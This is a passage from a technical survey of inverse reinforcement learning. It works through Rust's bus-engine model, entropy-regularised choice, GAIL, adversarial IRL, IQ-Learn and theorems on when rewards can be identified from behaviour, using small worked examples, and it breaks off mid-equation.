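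He also tested whether Zurcher planned ahead, by comparing the main model with one in which the discount factor is zero, so only the current month matters. The model with planning fitted significantly better for the newer buses and for all the buses together, but the result for the 1975 buses was borderline. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found an error in how the original program coded mileage after a replacement, but correcting it barely changed the test results.

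The evidence for planning depends on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust allowed them to follow a cubic curve, the model without planning fitted the combined data for all the buses as well as the model with planning. A manager who ignores the future can make the same decisions as one who plans ahead, if his monthly costs rise much faster. Rust rejected the short-sighted model partly because it required costs to rise implausibly fast.

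As another check, Rust showed Zurcher several curves for the probability of replacement at each mileage and asked which best described his behaviour. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, which came from the planning model with simple cost functions. The short-sighted model predicted a rise to more than 20%.

The data gave less support to the assumption that ε is drawn anew each month. If Zurcher's unrecorded reasons lasted from one month to the next, his previous decision would help to predict the current one even after accounting for mileage. Rust found strong evidence of this for the newer buses but not for the 1975 ones. He suggested that lasting differences between buses might be the cause.

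### Why the two models are equivalent

Consider two agents with the same states, actions, transitions, reward r and discount factor. The first maximises reward plus its own entropy, with α = 1. The second receives r(s, a) + ε(a) for each action, sees every ε before choosing, and always takes the best action. The draws of ε are independent across actions and over time, and follow a Gumbel distribution with a mean of zero:

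P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x + c))), where c ≈ 0.577

Kang proves that the two agents behave identically. Let Q(s, a) be the second agent's expected total from taking action a, leaving out the current ε. It chooses the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). This largest value is below x only if the value of every action is below x, so

P(largest ≤ x) = Πₐ exp(−exp(−(x + c − Q(s, a))))

Multiplying the outer exponentials adds up the inner ones, which gives

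P(largest ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x + c − L))), where L = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

This is the original Gumbel distribution shifted by L, so its mean is L. The second agent's average value in state s is therefore V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), which is the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so both agents have the same Q and V.

To find the choice probabilities, raise one action's Q by a tiny amount. The largest value rises by the same amount if the agent was going to choose that action, and otherwise stays the same. The probability of choosing the action is therefore the derivative of L with respect to its Q:

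π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

This is the softmax policy, so both agents choose each action with the same probability in every state and produce the same distribution of paths. ∎

For other temperatures, the scale of the Gumbel distribution must equal α. The match also depends on the distribution's shape. If ε were normally distributed, for example, the choice probabilities would differ from the softmax ones and have no simple formula.

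The first agent's entropy equals the average ε of the actions that the second agent chooses. When the second agent chooses an action that has probability π(a | s), the action's ε averages −log π(a | s). In the two-state example, the agent heads for the office 71% of the time, with an average ε of 0.34. The other 29% of the time, it has an unusually good reason to do otherwise, with an average ε of 1.24. The overall average is 0.60 per step, which is the entropy of a 71–29 choice.

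### What the randomness is worth

The two models explain the same behaviour differently. In Rust's model, people always do what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer doesn't know all their reasons. In the entropy model, the agent directly prefers to vary its behaviour. Rawat and Rust doubt that people have such a preference, but the model accurately describes some computer programs. In soft Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method from 2017, the designer adds entropy to the reward so that the program keeps trying different actions.

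Entropy can also have other meanings. Ziebart and colleagues introduced it so that the observer would not predict more confidently than the data support, which requires no assumption about what the agent likes. Rawat and Rust cite Matějka and McKay, who in 2015 derived softmax choices from a penalty on gathering information about the options. That model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person has learned along the way.

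Kang points out that records of states and actions, however many, cannot distinguish Rust's model from the entropy model, because the two models assign the same probability to any given record. The difference doesn't matter for predicting choices in the same environment, but it does for judging whether a policy makes people better off, which is one of the main reasons economists estimate rewards.

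Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts at home, and a planner considers two ways of taking over its decisions: a rule that always sends it to the office and keeps it there, or a machine that chooses at random with the agent's own probabilities of 71% and 29%. The table also includes a third explanation, that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model. In this example, that explanation predicts the same probabilities.

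| Why the agent's choices vary | Agent decides | Fixed rule | Random machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has reasons the observer can't see | 12.41 | 9 | 6.40 |
| It likes variety for its own sake | 12.41 | 9 | 12.41 |
| It makes mistakes | 6.40 | 9 | 6.40 |

Under the fixed rule, the agent loses 3.41 if its choices reflect hidden reasons or a taste for variety, but gains 2.60 if they are mistakes. The random machine does not harm an agent that likes variety. An agent with hidden reasons loses 6.01, because the machine copies how often the agent chooses each action but not when. A program that replaced Zurcher's engines at random, using his own probabilities at each mileage, would be indistinguishable from him in Rust's records, but it might replace an engine on a day when every service bay was full.

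Other evidence could help to distinguish the explanations. If the drivers' reports and the workshop's schedule made Zurcher's decisions much easier to predict, then at least some of the apparent randomness came from reasons missing from the original records. If they made no difference, his decisions might still depend on something that nobody had written down.

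## Neural-network rewards and adversarial training, 2015 to 2021

Maximum causal entropy corrected the treatment of random outcomes, but the method was still practical only for small problems. Researchers had to design the features by hand, know the transition probabilities, and solve the whole MDP again every time they adjusted the weights.

Robotics made all three requirements hard to meet. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) lists features that earlier researchers had designed for particular tasks, such as the distance between a table-tennis ball and the opponent's elbow. Nobody can write down the exact transition probabilities for a robot arm that pours almonds into a cup. Planning also takes a lot of computation because, as Rawat and Rust explain, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven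 speeds. Dividing the range of each into only ten values gives 10¹⁴ states, and every round of value iteration has to update all of them.

### A network in place of the weighted sum

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a weighted sum of features. A neural network with parameters θ takes a description of each state and outputs its reward. Let μ_E(s) be the expert's expected number of visits to state s and μ(s) the model's. The gradient of the log-likelihood L is

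∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [μ_E(s) − μ(s)] ∂r(s)/∂θ

The bracketed term is the difference between the expert's count and the model's count for each state. The last factor is the effect of each parameter on the reward, which standard software computes by backpropagation. If the network has a single linear layer, the formula reduces to the 2008 method. With more layers, the fitting problem is no longer convex, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum.

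One of their tests, Binaryworld, shows why a weighted sum can fail. Each square of a grid is randomly red or blue, and the features are the colours of the nine squares in a 3 × 3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. In a weighted sum, turning a given square blue always changes the reward by the same amount, so no weights can produce this pattern.

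The demonstrations included 30% random actions. In Binaryworld, on both the training maps and new ones, the network lost much less value than the linear method or a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards. On an easier test, where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects, the Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations, but the network caught up with more. Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained a network on the raw map, without precomputed features, and it approached the same performance given more data. Their algorithm still used known transitions and ran value iteration at every update.

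### Estimating the normaliser by sampling

Guided cost learning removed both of these requirements. The obstacle in the maximum-entropy formula is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths. Finn and colleagues estimated it by importance sampling. They drew M paths ζ₁, …, ζ_M from a known distribution q and computed

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some paths more often than others. For example, with a reward that halves a route's probability for each extra minute, the 10-minute and 12-minute routes to the office have exp(reward) values of 4/4096 and 1/4096, so Z is 5/4096. The table shows what a single sampled path contributes to the estimate, in units of 1/4096.

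| Share of samples on the 10-minute route | From a 10-minute sample | From a 12-minute sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 1% | 400 | 1.01 |

All three sampling distributions give the right value of Z on average, but with the last one, a small sample will probably contain only 12-minute routes and give an estimate of about a fifth of the true value. The distribution with an 80% share gives exactly 5 for every sample, but it is the maximum-entropy distribution itself, which the observer doesn't know before fitting the reward.

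Finn and colleagues therefore improved the sampling distribution and the reward together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the recorded paths to the sample.
2. Adjust the network to raise the reward of the demonstrated paths and lower that of the sampled ones, giving each sampled path a weight proportional to exp(r)/q.
3. Improve the controller slightly for the new reward plus entropy, using simple models of the transitions fitted to the latest paths.
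4. Repeat.

The controller moves towards high-reward paths, which contribute most to the partition function Z. The algorithm never has to solve the whole planning problem between reward updates.

A network with thousands of parameters can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues penalised rewards that change abruptly along a path and favoured rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration. Both preferences suit tasks with a clear end point, but the designer chooses them, as with Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards.

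The method learned two tasks on a real robot, each from 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand. In the first, the robot placed a dish in a rack. The researchers' hand-written cost function for this task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second, the robot used a camera to locate a cup and poured almonds into it. The table gives success rates, including those of relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method that does not adapt q.

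| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained together with the reward | New controller trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column shows whether the reward is useful on its own, and for pouring it usually was not. Finn and colleagues acknowledged that on complex tasks the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, near the sampled paths. They pointed out that one can still use the controller without the reward.

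### Imitation without a reward

If the reward is going to be discarded, learning it may be unnecessary. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, and looked for a way to find that policy directly. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state:

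ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The entries of an occupancy measure are feature counts with one feature for every state–action pair. Ho and Ermon proved that maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with the expert's occupancy measure, provided that the learner knows this measure exactly and the reward can be any function of state and action. The reward values are the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints, as the weights w were in the derivation with features.

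Matching the occupancy measure still doesn't reproduce every pattern of behaviour. In the two-state example, the demonstrator tosses a single coin to choose between home and the office. An agent that leaves home with probability 1/11 at each step and then stays at the office has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, as well as the same feature counts. Ho and Ermon's method would return this agent, because it searches only over policies that choose each action based only on the current state.

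Exact matching is impractical with few demonstrations, since it forbids every action that the expert happened not to take in the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore generalised the problem. Let c be a cost function, the negative of a reward, and let ψ(c) be a penalty on it. IRL with this penalty, followed by reinforcement learning, finds the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max_c [ Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) − ψ(c) ]

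Here H is causal entropy and ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The penalty determines how the method measures the distance between the learner and the expert. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, gives Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature counts.

Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the problem into one of training two networks against each other, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). The resulting algorithm, GAIL, alternately trains a discriminator D and the learner's policy. D learns to estimate the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert and not the learner. The policy is updated with −log(1 − D) as the reward, so that actions typical of the expert receive a higher reward. This training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, which is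 zero only when they are equal.

In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid robot task, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simple arm to a target. GAIL also needed a lot of practice in the simulator, about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

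### Why the discriminator is not a reward

The discriminator's output depends on the learner as well as the expert. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it approaches

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

Suppose the expert is the soft-optimal agent from the two-state example, which starts at home and heads for the office 71% of the time. The table shows the best discriminator against three learners.

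| State and action | Learner tosses a coin at every step | Learner always heads for the office | Learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 27% | 100% | 50% |
| Home, move | 48% | 72% | 50% |
| Office, stay | 67% | 34% | 50% |
| Office, move | 45% | 100% | 50% |

Staying at the office earns the most reward against the first learner and the least against the second. The second learner visits the office more often than the expert, so the low reward pushes it back toward the expert's behaviour. When training succeeds, every action earns the same reward. A new agent trained on that reward would not learn to prefer any action, even in the original environment. Kang notes that the discriminator gives the ratio of two occupancy measures, and that nobody can extract a reward from it without further assumptions.

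### The adversarial IRL discriminator

A discriminator with a different form can retain information about the expert at the end of training. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) showed that a sampling-based version of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to training a GAN whose discriminator also receives the probability of each sample under the generator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked poorly when the discriminator judged whole paths. Their method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, judges single steps:

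D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [ exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) ]

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a trainable function. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Collect paths with the current policy.
2. Train f so that D distinguishes the expert's steps from the learner's.
3. Improve the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The average of −log π(a | s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus entropy.

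If the learner matches the expert exactly, the best D is again 1/2 everywhere. But D can equal 1/2 only if exp(f) equals π(a | s), and the learner's policy is now the expert's. Therefore

f(s, a, s′) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q and V are the expert's soft values with a temperature of 1. This difference is called the soft advantage. It contains the expert's choice probabilities and nothing else.

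The advantage is the true reward shaped with the potential V, so it transfers as badly as the shaped reward that made an exactly optimal agent repeat its old actions after the swap. A soft-optimal agent rewarded with this advantage, log π_E(a | s), copies the expert's old probabilities whatever the new transitions are. If the agent's value is zero in every state, its Q(s, a) equals log π_E(a | s). The log-sum-exp of Q over actions is then log 1 = 0, so zero solves the soft Bellman equation and the agent's policy is π_E.

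### Separating the reward from the value

Fu and colleagues tried to extract a transferable reward by building potential shaping into f:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The intention is for g to become the reward and h the value, which acts as the potential. The following proof combines their argument with the more precise version in Kang's 2026 lecture notes. Assume that the true reward r depends only on the state, that each action has a certain outcome s′, and that training has reached the exact optimum. By the soft Bellman equation, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so

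g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible step. Write Δ(s) for h(s) − V(s). Rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) − [g(s) − r(s)]

The right-hand side depends only on s. If two actions in s lead to different states, Δ must therefore be equal in those two states. Draw a link between any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. If every state is reachable in one step from somewhere, and the links connect all the states, then Δ has the same value c everywhere. Substituting c gives

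g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c and h(s) = V(s) + c ∎

In the two-state example, the agent can reach both A and B from A, so the states are linked. The true rewards are 0 and 1, and the soft values are 12.41 and 13.41. If c is 10, AIRL returns rewards of 1 and 2 and potentials of 22.41 and 23.41. The rewards still differ by 1, as they should, and adding the same constant to both does not change the optimal policy.

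### When the reward depends on actions

If g may depend on the action, the separation fails completely. For any potential h, setting

g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + h(s) − γh(s′)

fits the expert perfectly. With h = 0, for example, g is the advantage, which only copies the expert.

Restricting g to states solves this problem only if the true reward also depends only on the state. The two-state agent that enjoys travelling to the office behaves exactly like the one that wants to be there. AIRL would recover a reward for being at the office in both cases, because a state-only g cannot represent a reward for travelling.

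For some action-dependent rewards, no exact fit exists. Suppose the agent merely dislikes moving. It prefers to stay when it is at home, which requires h to be higher at home than at the office, but it also prefers to stay when it is at the office, which requires the opposite.

Fu and colleagues also stated a converse, that a reward which leads to the right policy under all transitions must depend only on the state. This is correct for rewards that depend on states and actions, but not for rewards that also depend on the next state, which their theorem includes. When every action has the same effect, an agent with a state-only reward is indifferent between actions, so a reward that distinguishes between them would change its behaviour. But adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the state actually reached, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any transitions.

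### When outcomes are random

Suppose "move" at home sometimes fails and leaves the agent there. The function f then has the same value for a failed move as for staying, since both steps start and end at home. At the optimum, though, f must equal the log probability of whichever action the expert chose. It can't equal the log probabilities of both moving and staying unless the expert is equally likely to choose either, so an exact optimum usually doesn't exist.

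Kang considers a weaker requirement, that f equals the advantage on average over the possible next states. Even this may leave the reward undetermined. Suppose that from any of the three places in the café example, the agent can either go home or take a bus that drops it at the office or the café with equal probability. These rewards lead to the same behaviour:

| | Home | Office | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
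| First reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bus trip is worth 1/2 on average under either reward, and the agent has no further control over where it ends up. All three places are linked, but we can't tell from the expert's behaviour which destination it likes. If the driver later lets passengers choose their stop, the agent will go to the office under the first reward and to the café under the second. This is also a counterexample to another theorem in the 2017 paper, which says that if the states are linked, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy will transfer to all transitions. The proof assumes that when average potentials are equal, the potentials of individual states are equal too, which is valid only when outcomes are certain.

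With random transitions, it must also be true that no potential except a constant has the same average after every action. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the transitions. This makes an exact fit possible in principle, but it would not help an observer of the bus passenger.

### When the states are not linked

Suppose the agent can go from home to the office or the café, but from either one it can only return home. The office and the café are linked, because both are one step from home, but home is not linked to either. The agent is at home every second step whatever it does, so raising home's reward from 0 to 5 adds the same amount to the total reward of every path from a given start.

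If the true rewards are 0 at home, 1 at the office and 0.5 at the café, AIRL can therefore return 5, 1 and 0.5. Under both rewards, the agent goes to the office rather than the café. If the agent can later stay where it is, it will stay at the office under the true reward but at home under the recovered one. Demonstrations from an environment that already had this option would have linked all three places.

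A state that the agent can never enter from another state causes a similar problem. If every path starts at a hotel and never returns to it, g and h can both rise there by the same amount, however large, without changing f.

### When training stops early

The theorem assumes a perfect match between learner and expert, but actual training only approximates one. The effect of a mismatch is easy to calculate if f is otherwise free to reach its best value. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the discounted times that the expert and the learner spend in state s. The best discriminator then has

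f(s, a, s′) = log π_E(a | s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

The extra term depends only on the state, so it goes into g and distorts the recovered reward. In the two-state example, the true difference between the office and home is 1. If the learner is still tossing a coin at every step, AIRL gives a difference of 1.78. If the learner heads for the office 99% of the time, the difference is −0.53, which makes home appear better than the office. These errors help during training because they push the learner towards the expert's behaviour, but they become a problem when someone stops training and uses g elsewhere.

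Fu and colleagues observed a related problem in practice. A reward can lose the signals it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new agent on it from scratch. They reduced the effect by including steps from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data. Kang adds that adversarial training may not converge, or may settle on a poor solution.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

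Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they changed the transitions, an agent trained on this reward performed optimally, while one trained on a state–action reward did only slightly better than chance. The theorem does not guarantee this success, because the transition probabilities were random, but the result is consistent with Kang's analysis, since transitions drawn at random almost always satisfy the additional condition on averages.

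In one continuous-control task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training a wall forced it to go round on the left, and in the test it had to go round on the right. The state-only version of AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. State–action rewards favoured the old path, which was now blocked. Higher scores are better in this task. The policy learned by GAIL scored −29.9, and the method that evaluates whole paths scored −40.2 with state–action rewards and −41.8 with state-only ones.

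In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs.

| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy, whole-path method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy, whole-path method, state–action reward | −44.8 |
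| GAIL's original policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The ant with AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. None of the other learned rewards or policies moved it forwards. Its score was about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward, so the recovered reward transferred but was not equivalent to the true one. In these control experiments, the reward part g was linear and only the potential h was a neural network.

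Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance on tasks without any transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state–action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with 1,642.8 for GAIL and 1,811.2 for the expert. AIRL's lower state-only score suggests that the expert's reward depended on more than the state. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried to make state–action rewards transferable by basing the potential on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. This is another assumption about the reward, since the demonstrations fit every choice of potential equally well.

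### Learning the action values directly

*IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids the contest between two networks. Given any function Q, the soft Bellman equation defines a reward for which Q is the correct action value:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_Q(s′), where V_Q(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

The method therefore trains only Q and computes the reward, r_Q, from it afterwards. Kang shows that, given the full distribution of the expert's behaviour, the method's objective reduces to two parts. The first is the average log probability of the expert's actions under the softmax policy for Q, which is also the objective of behaviour cloning. The second is a penalty on the size of r_Q, which in the simplest version is proportional to the square of r_Q.

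Adding any function of the state to Q leaves the softmax policy unchanged and adds a shaping term to r_Q. The log probability therefore cannot distinguish between shaped rewards, and the penalty alone selects one of them. For the soft-optimal expert in the two-state example, a very small penalty selects these rewards:

| State and action | True reward | Reward selected by the penalty |
|---|---|---|
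| Home, stay | 0 | −0.64 |
| Home, move | 0 | −0.12 |
| Office, stay | 1 | 0.30 |
| Office, move | 1 | −0.22 |

Under either reward, a soft-optimal agent matches the expert, who heads for the office 71% of the time. If the two actions swap their effects, a soft-optimal agent with the true reward still heads there 71% of the time, but one with the selected reward does so only 46% of the time.

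## What behaviour can identify: the theorems, 2002 to 2026

Kang reports that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, long before IQ-Learn, that in models like Rust's, two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) gave the corresponding result for agents that maximise reward plus entropy in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

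### The equivalence theorem

Fix the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a temperature of 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be two rewards that depend on the state and action. They have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof of the "if" direction follows the earlier one for exactly optimal agents, with the log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. Subtracting Φ(s) from every action value in state s lowers their log-sum-exp by Φ(s), just as it lowers their maximum, and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

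For the "only if" half, take the logarithm of the softmax formula, which gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the reward plus the discounted future value and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

If r₁ and r₂ share the policy π, subtracting one version of this formula from the other cancels log π. What remains is the shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the soft values for the two rewards. ∎

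Cao and colleagues add that V can be any function of the state, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n numbers remain unknown. In the two-state example, the observer learns two probabilities but has four rewards to find. One of the two missing numbers is a constant that can be added to every reward without changing the behaviour. The other determines how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to.

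### The log-policy reward

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest member of the family, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). For the soft-optimal expert in the two-state example, this reward is −0.341 for each action that leads to the office (moving in A, staying in B) and −1.241 for the other two. This reward exactly reproduces the expert's probabilities of 71% and 29%. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator". It is also the soft advantage that adversarial IRL reaches before any attempt to separate reward from value.

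If the effects of the two actions are swapped in A only, so that "stay" leads to the office, an agent with the true reward plans again and chooses "stay" in A with probability 0.711. An agent with the log-policy reward still chooses "move" with probability 0.711, which now keeps it at home. Measured by the true reward, it earns a total of 4.19 from A instead of 6.40. Both rewards fitted the original behaviour perfectly, so an observer could not have told them apart with any amount of data from the original environment.

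### Anchor actions

Economists usually fill in the missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar and proves it in a few steps. Write a₀ for the anchor action in state s. Applying the formula for r to a₀ and rearranging gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

Only V is unknown. The equation has the form of the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, so it has exactly one solution. Substituting that solution into the formula for r gives the reward of every other action.

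In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that staying at home earns 0 and that moving away from the office earns 1. The equations are

- V(A) = 0 + 1.241 + 0.9 V(A), so V(A) = 12.41
- V(B) = 1 + 1.241 + 0.9 V(A), so V(B) = 13.41

This then gives the correct rewards for both moving in A (−0.341 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 13.41 = 0) and staying in B (−0.341 + 13.41 − 0.9 × 13.41 = 1).

If the observer instead sets both anchors to 0, both values are 12.41, and each of the expert's two preferred actions appears to earn 0.9. This wrong reward fits as well as the right one. It equals the log-policy reward plus 1.241, so it fails in the same way after the swap.

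A similar error could arise with bus engines. Suppose the company can sell its used engines, and an engine sells for less the more miles it has run. Replacing an engine then costs more at high mileage, but an observer who assumes a constant replacement cost can still fit the manager's decisions. The estimated running costs will include roughly the engine's monthly loss in resale value. If the buses later travel twice as far each month, the engines will lose value faster, but the model's running costs will still include the old amount.

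Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that it rules out no behaviour, since some reward fits the behaviour whatever anchor values the observer chooses. For the same reason, the observer can never detect a wrong choice from behaviour, even though the choice affects predictions for a new environment.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalises anchors to any rule that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. One such rule makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. Researchers also commonly choose the reward with the smallest sum of squares. The table applies these rules to the same expert and shows how often the resulting agent heads for the office from home after the swap in A.

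| Rule for choosing the reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Heads for the office after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anchors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Both anchors set to 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 29% |
| Rewards sum to zero in each state | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 29% |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 50% |

Every row fits the expert perfectly before the swap. The correct anchors contain information that the observer obtained elsewhere, while the other rules are conventions that only make the answer unique. The same equation adds information if its value comes from an invoice or, as van der Laan and colleagues suggest, from a separate data set of recorded rewards, but not if the value is set to zero for convenience.

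### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with no such records may still be willing to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. If two actions earn the same immediate reward, any difference in their probabilities must come from the states they lead to:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

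Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some V satisfies all of these equations. In the two-state example, the equation for A is 0.9 = 0.9(V(B) − V(A)), and the equation for B is −0.9 = 0.9(V(A) − V(B)). Both give V(B) − V(A) = 1, so the formula for r gives the office a reward 1 higher than home's.

For the agent that only dislikes moving, the two equations contradict each other, so the observer can reject the assumption. Cao and colleagues suggest then using the least-squares solution, which by one measure makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. If the agent stays where it is 71% of the time in either place, this solution sets V(A) = V(B) and correctly makes the reward for moving 0.9 lower than for staying. The method works here because home and the office are equally valuable to this agent, and it would not work in general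 if they weren't.

Passing the test does not prove the assumption, since the agent that enjoys travelling to the office would pass it too. The solution must also be unique up to a constant, which it was not for the bus passenger who could not choose between the office and the café. Cao and colleagues show that it is unique if the states are linked, as adversarial IRL requires, and every state offers as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. The passenger's case fails the second condition because it has two actions but three possible destinations.

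### A known deadline

Even a reward that depends on the action can sometimes be identified from a single environment, if the agent knows when the task will end. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied agents that maximise reward plus entropy over a fixed number of steps, where outcomes are deterministic and the reward function stays the same from step to step.

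No future rewards remain at the last step, so behaviour there depends only on immediate ones. The two-state agent with the true reward then has no reason to prefer either action and chooses each half the time, but the agent that earns 9 for travelling to the office still moves there from home 99.99% of the time. With no deadline, the two agents would behave identically. One step before the end, the agent with the true reward heads for the office 71% of the time, which shows that the office is worth 1 more than home.

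Kim and colleagues proved that a long enough deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can get from any state and action to any other and the lengths of its possible round trips have no common divisor larger than 1. The agent that must return home after every visit to the office or café fails this test because all its round trips take an even number of steps. It would pass if it could stay put in one place. For larger problems, Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that runs the test in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

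They recommend that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences in a maze let the mouse stay still. The theorem also requires the mouse to know when the trial will end and to plan accordingly. The proof depends on the mouse's preferences at the last step, which it never reveals if it behaves as if the trial will go on forever.

Random outcomes can make it impossible to infer the reward from behaviour. In one of Kim and colleagues' counterexamples, every action leads to a completely random state, so the agent chooses at random no matter which states it prefers. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random transitions, provided that each state again offers enough actions with independent effects and that the observer knows the reward for the final state.

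### Several environments

A possible remedy for the problem the swap revealed with the log-policy reward is to observe the agent in both environments. Cao and colleagues credit Amin and Singh (2016) and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) with earlier results of this kind. For state-only rewards and agents without an entropy term, those papers showed that observing the agent in suitably chosen environments identifies the reward up to a constant and a positive scale.

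Well-chosen environments can help identify a reward. Suppose an exactly optimal expert must choose between staying at a café and taking a bus that goes to the office with probability p and home otherwise, and that the expert then remains at the chosen or resulting place for good. If home, the office and the café are worth 0, 1 and 0.5 per step, the expert takes the bus whenever p is above 1/2. By varying p, an observer can find this switching point and conclude that the café's reward is halfway between the other two. Choices of this kind can't reveal whether the office is worth 1 more than home or 1,000 more.

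With a soft-optimal agent and a known temperature, the probabilities also reveal the scale, and two environments can be enough. Suppose the observer sees the two-state expert before and after the swap in A. The expert's probabilities in B have not changed, and neither have the effects of its actions there. Writing the formula for r in B for both environments therefore shows that V(A) and V(B) are the same in both. In A, "stay" has probability 0.289 before the swap and 0.711 after it. Its reward must be the same each time, so

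−1.241 + V(A) − 0.9 V(A) = −0.341 + V(A) − 0.9 V(B)

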